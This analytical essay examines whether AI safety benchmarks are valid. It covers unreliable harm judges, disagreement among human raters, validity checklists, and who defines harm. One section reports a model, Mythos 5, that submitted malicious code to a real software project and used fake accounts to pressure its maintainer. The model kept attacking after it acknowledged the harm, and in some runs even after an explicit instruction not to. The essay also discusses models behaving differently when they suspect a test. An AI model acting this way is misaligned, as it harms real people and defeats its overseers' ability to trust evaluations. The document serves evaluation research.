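An attack's measured success rate depends on how the model is run. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable software settings, such as different conversation templates and numerical precision. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and dropped to 47% when they left out the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. Researchers also tend to have the model always pick the most probable next token, while chatbots in use choose partly at random. A model that looks safe in testing may therefore still sometimes produce harmful replies in use.

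Beyer and colleagues compared how two popular judges graded 5.27 million outputs. The resulting attack success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% for particular models, even though these models all derived from the same original. The choice of judge can therefore favour one model over another, but without human labels the comparison can't show which judge was right.

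Beyer and colleagues also consider the argument for continuing to use flawed metrics, which is that machine learning has advanced despite them. They cite Salaudeen and Hardt's finding that image models kept their ranking on a carelessly labelled dataset. Whether the same holds for safety scores depends on how the judge's errors are distributed.

### From true to measured harm

Suppose a share h of a model's replies is harmful. The judge misses some harmful replies (its false negative rate, FNR) and wrongly flags some harmless ones (its false positive rate, FPR). The measured harm rate is then

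m = h(1 − FNR) + (1 − h)FPR.

In an invented example, an automated judge checks 1,000 replies from each of two models, A and B, for harmfulness. It catches 90% of the harmful replies from both models, but it wrongly flags 10% of A's harmless replies and only 3% of B's, perhaps because A's style is more dramatic.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 50 | 100 |
| Of these, flagged | 45 | 90 |
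| Harmless replies | 950 | 900 |
| Of these, flagged | 95 | 27 |
| True harm rate | 5% | 10% |
| Measured harm rate | 14% | 11.7% |

Model A is half as harmful as Model B but gets the worse score, and two thirds of its flagged replies are harmless. If the judge had wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless replies from both models, B would have scored 18% and the models would have been ranked correctly, although the gap between them would have shrunk from five points to four. The differences in judge error that Beyer and colleagues found between models and between attacks are therefore more dangerous than errors that affect every model equally.

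Repeated attempts make false alarms more likely, because many evaluations count an attack as successful if the judge flags any one attempt. If its errors are independent, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of flagging at least one of 100 such replies. With 100 attempts per request, a perfectly safe model could therefore appear to fail on most requests.

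### Judges against human labels

The March 2026 audit, *A Coin Flip for Safety*, measured such errors with human labels. The team took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, and used five established attacks on four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. A judge called StrongREJECT screened the replies. People then rated 6,642 of those it flagged as harmful, from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the team counted ratings of 3 or above as harmful.

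By that standard, 1,437 of the flagged replies were harmful and 5,205 were not. The paper swaps the percentages, giving 78% as harmful, but that can't be right because it also reports that each higher rating was rarer than the one below it. StrongREJECT was therefore correct about roughly 22% of the replies in this sample.

The team next tested four other judges on 2,746 replies, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy varied with the combination of model and attack. On replies to requests without an attack, the HarmBench judge was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for a larger Gemma model. Changing the threshold at which a judge calls a reply harmful did not help much. For one judge on Llama's replies, the AUC, which does not depend on the threshold, was between 0.48 and 0.64.

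People labelled only replies that StrongREJECT had already flagged, so these figures do not mean that judges are useless on ordinary conversations. The sample left out the many plain refusals that almost any judge grades correctly. Earlier tests found much higher agreement with people partly because they included these easy cases. The audit also does not show how many harmful replies StrongREJECT missed. Still, attack research depends on the replies that a judge flags, so near-random accuracy on them is a serious fault.

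The team adjusted published results by multiplying each attack's reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that were really harmful. In one comparison, the top-ranked attack fell to last place. The correction is rough because it ignores harmful replies that the judge missed and treats a request with one flagged reply like a request with several. At 22% precision, a single flag has a 22% chance of being right, but the chance that at least one of five flags is right is 71% (1 − 0.78⁵) if the errors are independent. The team therefore recommends collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first. In practice the gain will be smaller, since a judge that misclassifies one reply to a request will probably misclassify similar ones.

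Having several judges vote didn't solve the problem either. On some requests, the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. One judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17% on replies that all the others had misjudged. The judges' agreement is no better evidence than agreement between crime-prediction tools that all rely on arrest data.

The team's remedy is ReliableBench, which keeps the 41 requests whose replies the judges graded most accurately. Average accuracy rises to 70%, from a starting point the paper gives as both 53% and 57%, but the judges would still be wrong about three replies in ten. Part of the gain may be luck, because the team used the same labels to choose the requests and to measure the improvement. The selection also changes what the benchmark measures, because it drops harms that are hard to recognise, which might include subtle propaganda, and keeps obvious ones.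 ReliableBench should give a fairer comparison of two attacks than the full set, but a good score on it covers less of what people mean by harmlessness.

### When people disagree about harm

All these error rates assume that the human label is correct. In the audit, outside workers produced 4,272 of the labels after passing a quiz of ten examples that the team had already rated. The team reviewed 90 of their assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts. That is good evidence that people can apply a given rule consistently, but they might choose different rules if they weren't given one.

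The audit counted a response as harmful if the model complied with the harmful request, even if the instructions it gave would not work. Malicious code that could never run therefore counts as harmful. A judge that defines harm by real danger would label the same code harmless and lose accuracy in the audit, even though the label is correct under its own definition. Other studies that the audit cites found that many apparently successful attacks produced useless or invented information, so the choice of definition could affect many labels.

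Some disagreements about harm come from a lack of knowledge. Rando and colleagues note that most people can't tell whether instructions for a bomb would produce a working device. An expert could settle that question, but not whether a chatbot should discuss a drug that is legal in one country and banned in another. Schwinn and colleagues expect judgements of harm to vary with culture and personal values.

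If 60 of 100 raters call a reply harmful and 40 do not, a majority vote makes "harmful" the correct label. An automated judge is then marked right if it agrees with the 60 and wrong if it agrees with the 40, although no verdict could match more than 60 of the raters. Having the same raters label the replies again would help separate carelessness from real disagreement, because careless raters would often change their answers, whereas raters with different values would mostly repeat theirs.

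Beyer and colleagues see no universal definition of harmfulness. They would avoid the dispute by testing only whether attackers can make a model depart from its developer's intentions, using content that nearly all developers forbid. This makes comparisons between companies fairer, but it offers little to someone who thinks the developers' rules are too loose or too strict.

### Models that recognise the test

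Even when everyone agrees that a behaviour is harmful, a safety score can be hard to interpret, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs.

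In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation. They paused it just before the model submitted the code and edited the summary of the model's work so far to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. In separate runs, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

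After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Yet even with 16 edits, it attacked in every run. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A benchmark made up of questions would have given this model a good score. Six of the seven models compared often attacked after similar evidence led them to acknowledge the harm, although this depended partly on how the question was worded. When the question was simply whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

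Newer Claude models attacked less, and Opus 5.5 did not attack at all in the replay. Their written reasoning also showed more awareness that someone might be testing their alignment, meaning whether they act as intended. Training may have made them safer, or they may have become better at noticing tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say only that awareness of being tested may explain part of it.

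The attack rate alone isn't enough to decide between them. Suppose a model attacks in 40% of the runs in which it suspects nothing and never attacks when it suspects a test. If it becomes suspicious in 80% of runs instead of 10%, its overall attack rate falls from 36% to 8%, even though it still attacks in 40% of the runs in which it suspects nothing. Researchers could compare only the runs in which a model doesn't mention a test, but it might suspect one without mentioning it.

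The improvement also did not extend to every company's models. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, in a separate set of simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than two earlier OpenAI models. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

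A model may attack more if it believes its victims are imaginary, and less if it believes someone is grading its conduct. Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by claiming, on poor evidence, that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers keep such files. Some models say they are in a simulation even during real use, so Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour in a test as important evidence of a fault, whether or not the model thought the situation was real.

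## Validity checks and the choice of a definition

Several groups have turned ideas from psychological testing and engineering into general procedures for deciding what conclusions a benchmark score supports. Researchers can use these procedures to detect noisy scores, unreliable judges and overstated claims, but not to decide which of several defensible definitions of harm or fairness to adopt.

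### Four steps from a score to a claim

Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend a procedure that is standard in educational and psychological testing:

1. State the inference, including the property and the scope of the claim.
2. State the conditions under which the inference would be valid.
3. Gather evidence for and against each condition.
4. Narrow the inference to what the evidence supports, and repeat the steps if necessary.

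Suppose a team wants to claim that model A is less sycophantic than model B. Sycophancy roughly means telling users what they want to hear, which could include flattering them, agreeing with their politics or giving in to pressure. The team defines it as giving in to unfounded disagreement and limits the claim to English conversations.

The inference depends on three main conditions. There must be enough test questions, drawn from a defined pool and new to both models. The models must rank in the same order when the wording or subject changes. And if a model keeps its answer under pressure, that must not be because it never changes its answers.

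The team then gathers evidence. In these invented results, the first two tests use 400 factual questions that both models initially answered correctly.

| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when the user objects without a reason | 18% | 28% |
| Abandons a correct answer when the user says a teacher disagrees | 25% | 33% |
| Accepts a sound correction of a wrong answer | 55% | 85% |
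| Extra marks out of 10 for a poem if the user wrote it | 1.5 | 0.6 |

The 10-point gap in the first test has a 95% margin of error of about 6 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The second test suggests that the order stays the same when the wording changes. But the third shows that A also resists users who are right, and the fourth shows that A flatters writers more. The team could look for further evidence using an existing instrument, such as the psychometrically validated one in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026).

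The team has to drop its original claim, but it can still say that A abandons correct answers to factual questions less often than B when a user objects without good grounds. Another team might define sycophancy as responding to the person instead of the argument, and subtract the first row from the third. B would then lead by 57 points to 37, reversing the first team's ranking with the same data.

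Freiesleben and Zezulka illustrate the procedure with two cases. For ImageNet, they narrow the claim from scores to rankings. The other case is the Fragile Families Challenge, in which researchers submitted 160 models that tried to predict outcomes such as school grades and family hardship for American 15-year-olds. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best score for any outcome was 0.23. But the data covered only 4,242 families, and later interviews revealed causes missing from the survey, such as a pupil's strong support network outside the immediate family. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore claim only that predictions from the data typically available will probably be poor, rather than that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable, a possibility some researchers had raised.

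In both cases the procedure led to more careful claims, but neither case compares researchers who used it with researchers who didn't. The procedure also takes a lot of work, and broader claims need more evidence. Most people use benchmarks that somebody else built, so they often can't check how the makers chose the items or whether those items were in a model's training data.

### Checklists for benchmark makers

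Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to people who build benchmarks, each with a few items to check, 27 in all. The table compares the recommendations with practice in the 445 articles they reviewed.

| Recommendation | Practice in the reviewed articles |
|---|---|
| Define the target property | 78.2% gave a definition |
| Measure only that property | 21.1% required a structured format such as JSON, which can be difficult in itself |
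| Use representative items | 17.1% sampled at least some items at random |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | 42.6% reused data from existing benchmarks |
| Prepare for leaked test questions | No figure given |
| Compare models statistically | 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests |
| Analyse the models' errors | No figure given |
| Justify the benchmark's validity | 53.4% offered evidence of validity |

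The last figure is based on a loose criterion, because it includes articles whose authors merely suggested that their design better captured what users want. Only 35.2% compared their benchmark with others for a similar property.

Bean and colleagues accept that practical trade-offs will keep some benchmarks from satisfying every item on their checklist. They suggest that benchmark makers publish the completed checklist as an appendix and explain any items they skipped. When Bean and colleagues applied the checklist to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, they found that its makers had not analysed the models' errors, and that a model could reason correctly but lose the point through an arithmetic slip. They suggest letting models answer with a formula that the scoring software then evaluates.

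The recommendations come from the reviewers' notes and several rounds of discussion. Bean and colleagues report no trial showing that using the list helped a team build a better benchmark. People may also fill in the list differently, since the study's own reviewers agreed only moderately when two of them coded the same article. Following the recommendations mainly takes the benchmark makers' time, though writing new items instead of reusing old ones adds expense.

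A checklist for AI agent benchmarks has better evidence behind it. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) applied the checklist from *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had tasks that an agent could pass without the relevant ability, or could not pass even with it, and seven had faults in how they graded results. When the team used the checklist to revise CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, the overestimate of agents' performance fell by 33 percentage points, and security experts confirmed the improvement.

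This result comes from one benchmark, and the people who revised the benchmark also wrote the checklist. The target was also fairly clear, since experts can usually tell whether an attack on a computer system worked. The result gives good evidence that a checklist can find broken tasks and graders, but little evidence about whether one would improve a benchmark of harmlessness.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

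Salaudeen and colleagues start from the claim instead of the benchmark. They distinguish five kinds of validity and apply them to GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

| Kind of validity | What someone using GPQA has to check |
|---|---|
| Content | Whether the questions cover the relevant parts of each science |
| Criterion | Whether scores match or predict an accepted standard, such as a graduate exam |
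| Construct | Whether scores reflect reasoning and not just memory |
| External | Whether results hold for other question formats and settings |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on the scores |

The claim that a model is good at answering such multiple-choice questions mainly requires the first and fourth kinds of evidence. The claim that it would also do well in a PhD qualifying exam requires evidence that GPQA scores predict exam results, and Salaudeen and colleagues found none in the paper that introduced GPQA. A claim about general reasoning requires all five kinds.

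Validating a claim that a model "reasons" also requires a theory of how reasoning relates to other abilities and to observable behaviour. Psychologists call such a theory a nomological network. A network for human intelligence might link a test of mental arithmetic to working memory, and working memory to general ability. Salaudeen and colleagues concede that no such network exists for AI. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) requires one for capability benchmarks. If that is right, nobody can currently validate the claim that a model "reasons", however good the test.

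Under this framework, an imperfect benchmark can still be useful. GPQA may be a poor test of reasoning and still support a narrower claim about science questions, so researchers don't have to build a new test for every purpose. But Salaudeen and colleagues describe their work as a theoretical foundation, leave empirical study to others, and call their ratings of the GPQA claims subjective. More ambitious claims also take much more work to validate, from having experts review the questions to following a model's performance in real scientific work.

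### Scoring the benchmarks themselves

BenchRisk lists the ways a benchmark could fail, meaning lead someone to a wrong decision about a model, and what the benchmark's makers have done about each. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) examined 26 benchmarks and identified 57 possible failures and 196 measures against them.

Each failure has a severity s between 0 and 1 and a starting likelihood of 1. If measure i removes a share aᵢ of the likelihood and bᵢ of the severity, the remaining risk is

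s × Π(1 − aᵢ) × Π(1 − bᵢ),

and the benchmark earns the difference between this and s. For example, developers might run a benchmark so often that they end up tuning their models to it. McGregor and colleagues give this a severity of 0.8 and estimate that restricting access makes it 70% less likely. The remaining risk is 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.24, so the benchmark earns 0.56 points. They add up the points in five categories (correctness, consistency, comprehensiveness, intelligibility and longevity) and rescale each total to run from 0 to 100.

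AILuminate, a commercial safety benchmark, had the highest average score, 74. BBQ averaged 49 and GSM8K 31. Most benchmarks did worst on longevity because their makers had published the questions, which academic conferences encourage. BBQ scored 0 in that category.

There is little evidence yet that a high BenchRisk score means a better benchmark. McGregor and colleagues compared longevity scores with how quickly models improved on seven benchmarks. The pattern was what they expected, but they consider seven benchmarks far too few to draw a conclusion. They also compared BenchRisk with BetterBench, an earlier rating of benchmark quality, and found no significant relationship, which they explain by saying that the two ratings measure different things. The same explanation could apply to any two safety benchmarks that disagree, so ratings of benchmarks need validating as benchmarks do.

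The severities and percentages are expert estimates, and applying them takes judgement. When five members of the team scored BBQ separately, all five agreed on 117 of the 196 measures. Some of the team had helped build AILuminate, and they drew up the first version of the list while working on that benchmark and its predecessor. They acknowledge that this probably favours benchmarks they examined early. Future scores will depend on benchmark makers' own statements, without proof.

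Keeping a benchmark's questions secret helps it last longer by making it harder for developers to train on them, but it also prevents other researchers from finding bad questions or repeating the test. McGregor and colleagues therefore intend their advice only for benchmarks meant to guide practical decisions. That difference in purpose also helps explain why GSM8K scores 31 here even though Bean and colleagues consider it generally valid for school maths.

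### An order of checks for a metric

The procedures above involve many tests, so a team with limited time can start with the quickest. A metric that fails an early check usually isn't worth testing further.

| Check | Faults it can detect | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Scores that depend on chance or on too few items | Any error that is the same every time |
| Negative control | Points for doing nothing or for superficial features | Points for plausible but wrong answers |
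| Known-good case | Impossible tasks and graders that reject correct answers | Graders that also accept wrong answers |
| Agreement with related measures | A metric that mostly reflects its own format or quirks | Errors that all the measures share |
| Prediction of outcomes | Scores with no practical relevance | An outcome that is itself a bad target |

Repeatability is the first check because noise makes every later result hard to interpret. If two measures each have a repeatability of 0.5, the highest correlation to expect between them is about 0.5. Measuring the noise floor also shows which differences are too small to interpret. But *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can produce the same score every time and still miss much of what it is meant to measure.

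Negative controls can take very little work. In one part of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, some tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned empty replies passed 38% of the tasks in that part, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. Random and untrained baselines serve as negative controls for interpretability metrics.

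A known-good case tests the other end of the scale. For a practical task, this might be a program that carries out the correct solution. Where no correct answer exists naturally, researchers can sometimes create one, as they do with synthetic data for sparse autoencoders. For sycophancy, a team could instruct a model to flatter users a little, then a lot, and check that the score changes accordingly. This only requires people to agree on an obvious case, which they can often do even when they dispute the definition.

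A benchmark can pass both of these checks and still grade some answers incorrectly. In SWE-bench Verified, agents repair faults in software, and each repair is graded by a set of tests. Doing nothing should fail the tests and a correct repair should pass, but some incorrect repairs also pass. Zhu and colleagues cite work showing that this made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard places wrong. Negative controls should therefore include plausible mistakes as well as obvious ones.

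Researchers seem to rely most on checking whether a measure agrees with other measures (convergent validity), at least in a neighbouring field. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) reviews studies that use language models to measure social concepts in text, and finds that this check dominates. For eight tasks in six papers, the researchers reported no validation. *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?* (2026) explains why agreement isn't enough, since a model may assign the right labels by relying on superficial features. One sign of this was that a model's labels got worse when it was given more context, which should have helped if the model was using the concept itself.

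Prediction comes last because it takes the longest to check and because someone has to choose which outcome the scores should predict. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on investment banking work, shows how much a team can check before then. Its scores vary little between runs, an agent that does nothing scores 0, and its automated grader matches human grades more consistently than a second human does. *BankerToolBench* still describes its scores as only an approximate guide to an agent's usefulness in a bank.

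### Options for choosing a definition

Both definitions of sycophancy could pass all five checks. Each could give repeatable scores, expose a model that flatters everyone and predict something that users care about. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 critiques of benchmarks and concludes that no benchmark is neutral, because technical decisions also involve decisions about values. Those decisions can have legal effects, since the EU's AI Act uses benchmarks to help determine which general-purpose models pose systemic risks.

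If researchers agree on one definition, scores from different papers become comparable, and a critic can show that a method has failed. Bean and colleagues recommend also stating what the property excludes, for example that repeating a memorised answer is not reasoning. But people may forget that the definition was a choice. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) give the example of Perspective API, a program that scores text for toxicity. A popular benchmark relied on it, and many researchers came to treat its scores as the standard despite known biases. The program is due to shut down, so their results depend on a tool that nobody will be able to run.

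Reporting results under several definitions makes the disagreement visible. Yu and colleagues describe a study in which men rated the same chatbot replies as less toxic than women did, so readers may not be able to tell whose judgement a single majority label reflects. *A Cross Community Agenda for Speech AI* (2026) proposes that researchers routinely report how results change with the voice, the prompt and the task format. But a long list of scores also gives companies more chances to pick one that favours their model. If two models are equally good and a team compares them on five unrelated measures, each model has a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of winning at least one. Publishing the full list of measures in advance prevents the worst selective reporting, though a buyer who can afford only one model still has to decide which measure matters.

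Averaging the scores doesn't avoid that decision when the tests have different targets, because the average is effectively a new definition and somebody has to defend its weights. Kearns points out that many flawed measurements of an ability can together give a good estimate, because their errors tend to cancel out. That works if the errors are independent and all the tests have the same target.

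A team can also give the target a narrower name, as some researchers want to do with "unlearning". "Abandons correct answers when a user objects without a reason" is clumsy, but few people will misunderstand it. But readers usually want the answer to the broader question. A school choosing a chatbot has to decide whether it will mislead pupils by agreeing with them. If researchers report only a narrow score, people with less expertise have to make that judgment. A careful name also can't stop others from exaggerating. Branford and Kraft argue that a limited technical result easily becomes public evidence of "reasoning" or "safety" once it leaves the field.

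Judging a metric by its use can avoid the dispute over definitions, as in the example of choosing a reasoning test by how well it predicts software repairs. Salaudeen and colleagues also take this view, borrowing it from educational testing. The school might prefer B, because pupils need a tutor that recognises a good argument. The law on credit notices similarly narrows the choice of a faithfulness metric. But people may disagree about which outcome they want as much as about the definition. The company selling the tutor may want pupils to come back every day, while their parents want them to learn, and flattery could bring pupils back but harm their learning. The result also applies only to that use, so a hospital would have to judge the metrics again for its own.

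These options suit different users. Researchers who compare methods mostly need everyone to use the same definition, while a buyer with a specific task can judge by results on that task. A regulator has a harder choice because it acts for people whose interests conflict.

### Who gets to decide

Branford and Kraft argue that choosing a definition is an exercise of power. They draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who described several forms of oppression that can arise without anyone intending harm, and they find four of them in benchmarking. Researchers work to raise scores that mainly benefit large companies (exploitation). Groups without enough computing power can't compete (marginalisation). Others take part but have no say in the rules (powerlessness). The standards of one culture are treated as neutral (cultural imperialism).

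Branford and Kraft cite an earlier analysis of 20 question-answering datasets, led by Kraft, which found that several had too many questions about men and Western places. Elite Western institutions had created most of the popular datasets. They also point to FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that OpenAI paid for. OpenAI and Epoch AI kept the arrangement secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model's high score, and their agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems was only verbal. Branford and Kraft think most researchers mean well, but they call the injustice avoidable because well-funded laboratories could change the system and haven't.

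Branford and Kraft's evidence about who creates benchmarks is stronger than their evidence about the effects. They go too far when they say that a lack of validity evidence makes many benchmarks "largely useless". Missing evidence doesn't show that a benchmark is faulty, and even benchmarks with serious flaws have ranked image models consistently. Shared benchmarks can also help outsiders. In 2012 a university team won the ImageNet competition with AlexNet by about 11 percentage points, a result that was hard for the rest of the field to ignore. Branford and Kraft could reply that competing at the top now costs far more than a university can usually afford.

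Two projects on AI-generated images show how evaluation can be local, specific to a use and open to the people it affects. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) gives the example of people in Kerala judging pictures of their own material culture. Several pictures may be accurate, and the community can say which one shows it the way it wants to be seen. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), a community lead works with members to collect examples of how they prefer to be represented, and the researchers build a separate automated scorer for each community.

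An automated scorer also addresses a practical objection to participation. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) notes that workshop findings often end up in written reports, whereas developers need tests they can rerun on each new version of a system.

All this takes time and labour from people who may get little in return. The rubrics project suggests that communities could save effort by correcting a draft written by a language model, though the draft may steer them towards how the model portrays their culture. Involving more people also does not guarantee agreement. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), a platform on which experts and affected communities can help define what AI evaluations measure, acknowledges that people who agree on a broad property may disagree about how to measure it. A community lead also has to choose whose examples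 to include.

A more serious problem is that companies can invite participation without giving up control. If researchers have already fixed the categories, people who rate outputs against them supply labour but don't shape the definition. Branford and Kraft mention similar criticism of Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers compare two models' answers. Its critics complain that companies use the volunteers' judgements to improve their products, and that the format gives volunteers no way to discuss or dissent.

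Even communities with real authority over their own scorers can't settle which model a company should release to everyone. If different models do best on two communities' scorers, somebody has to decide how much weight to give each scorer. A company that decides this privately would keep much of the power that Branford and Kraft want it to share, so they ask regulators to provide places where people can contest such decisions.
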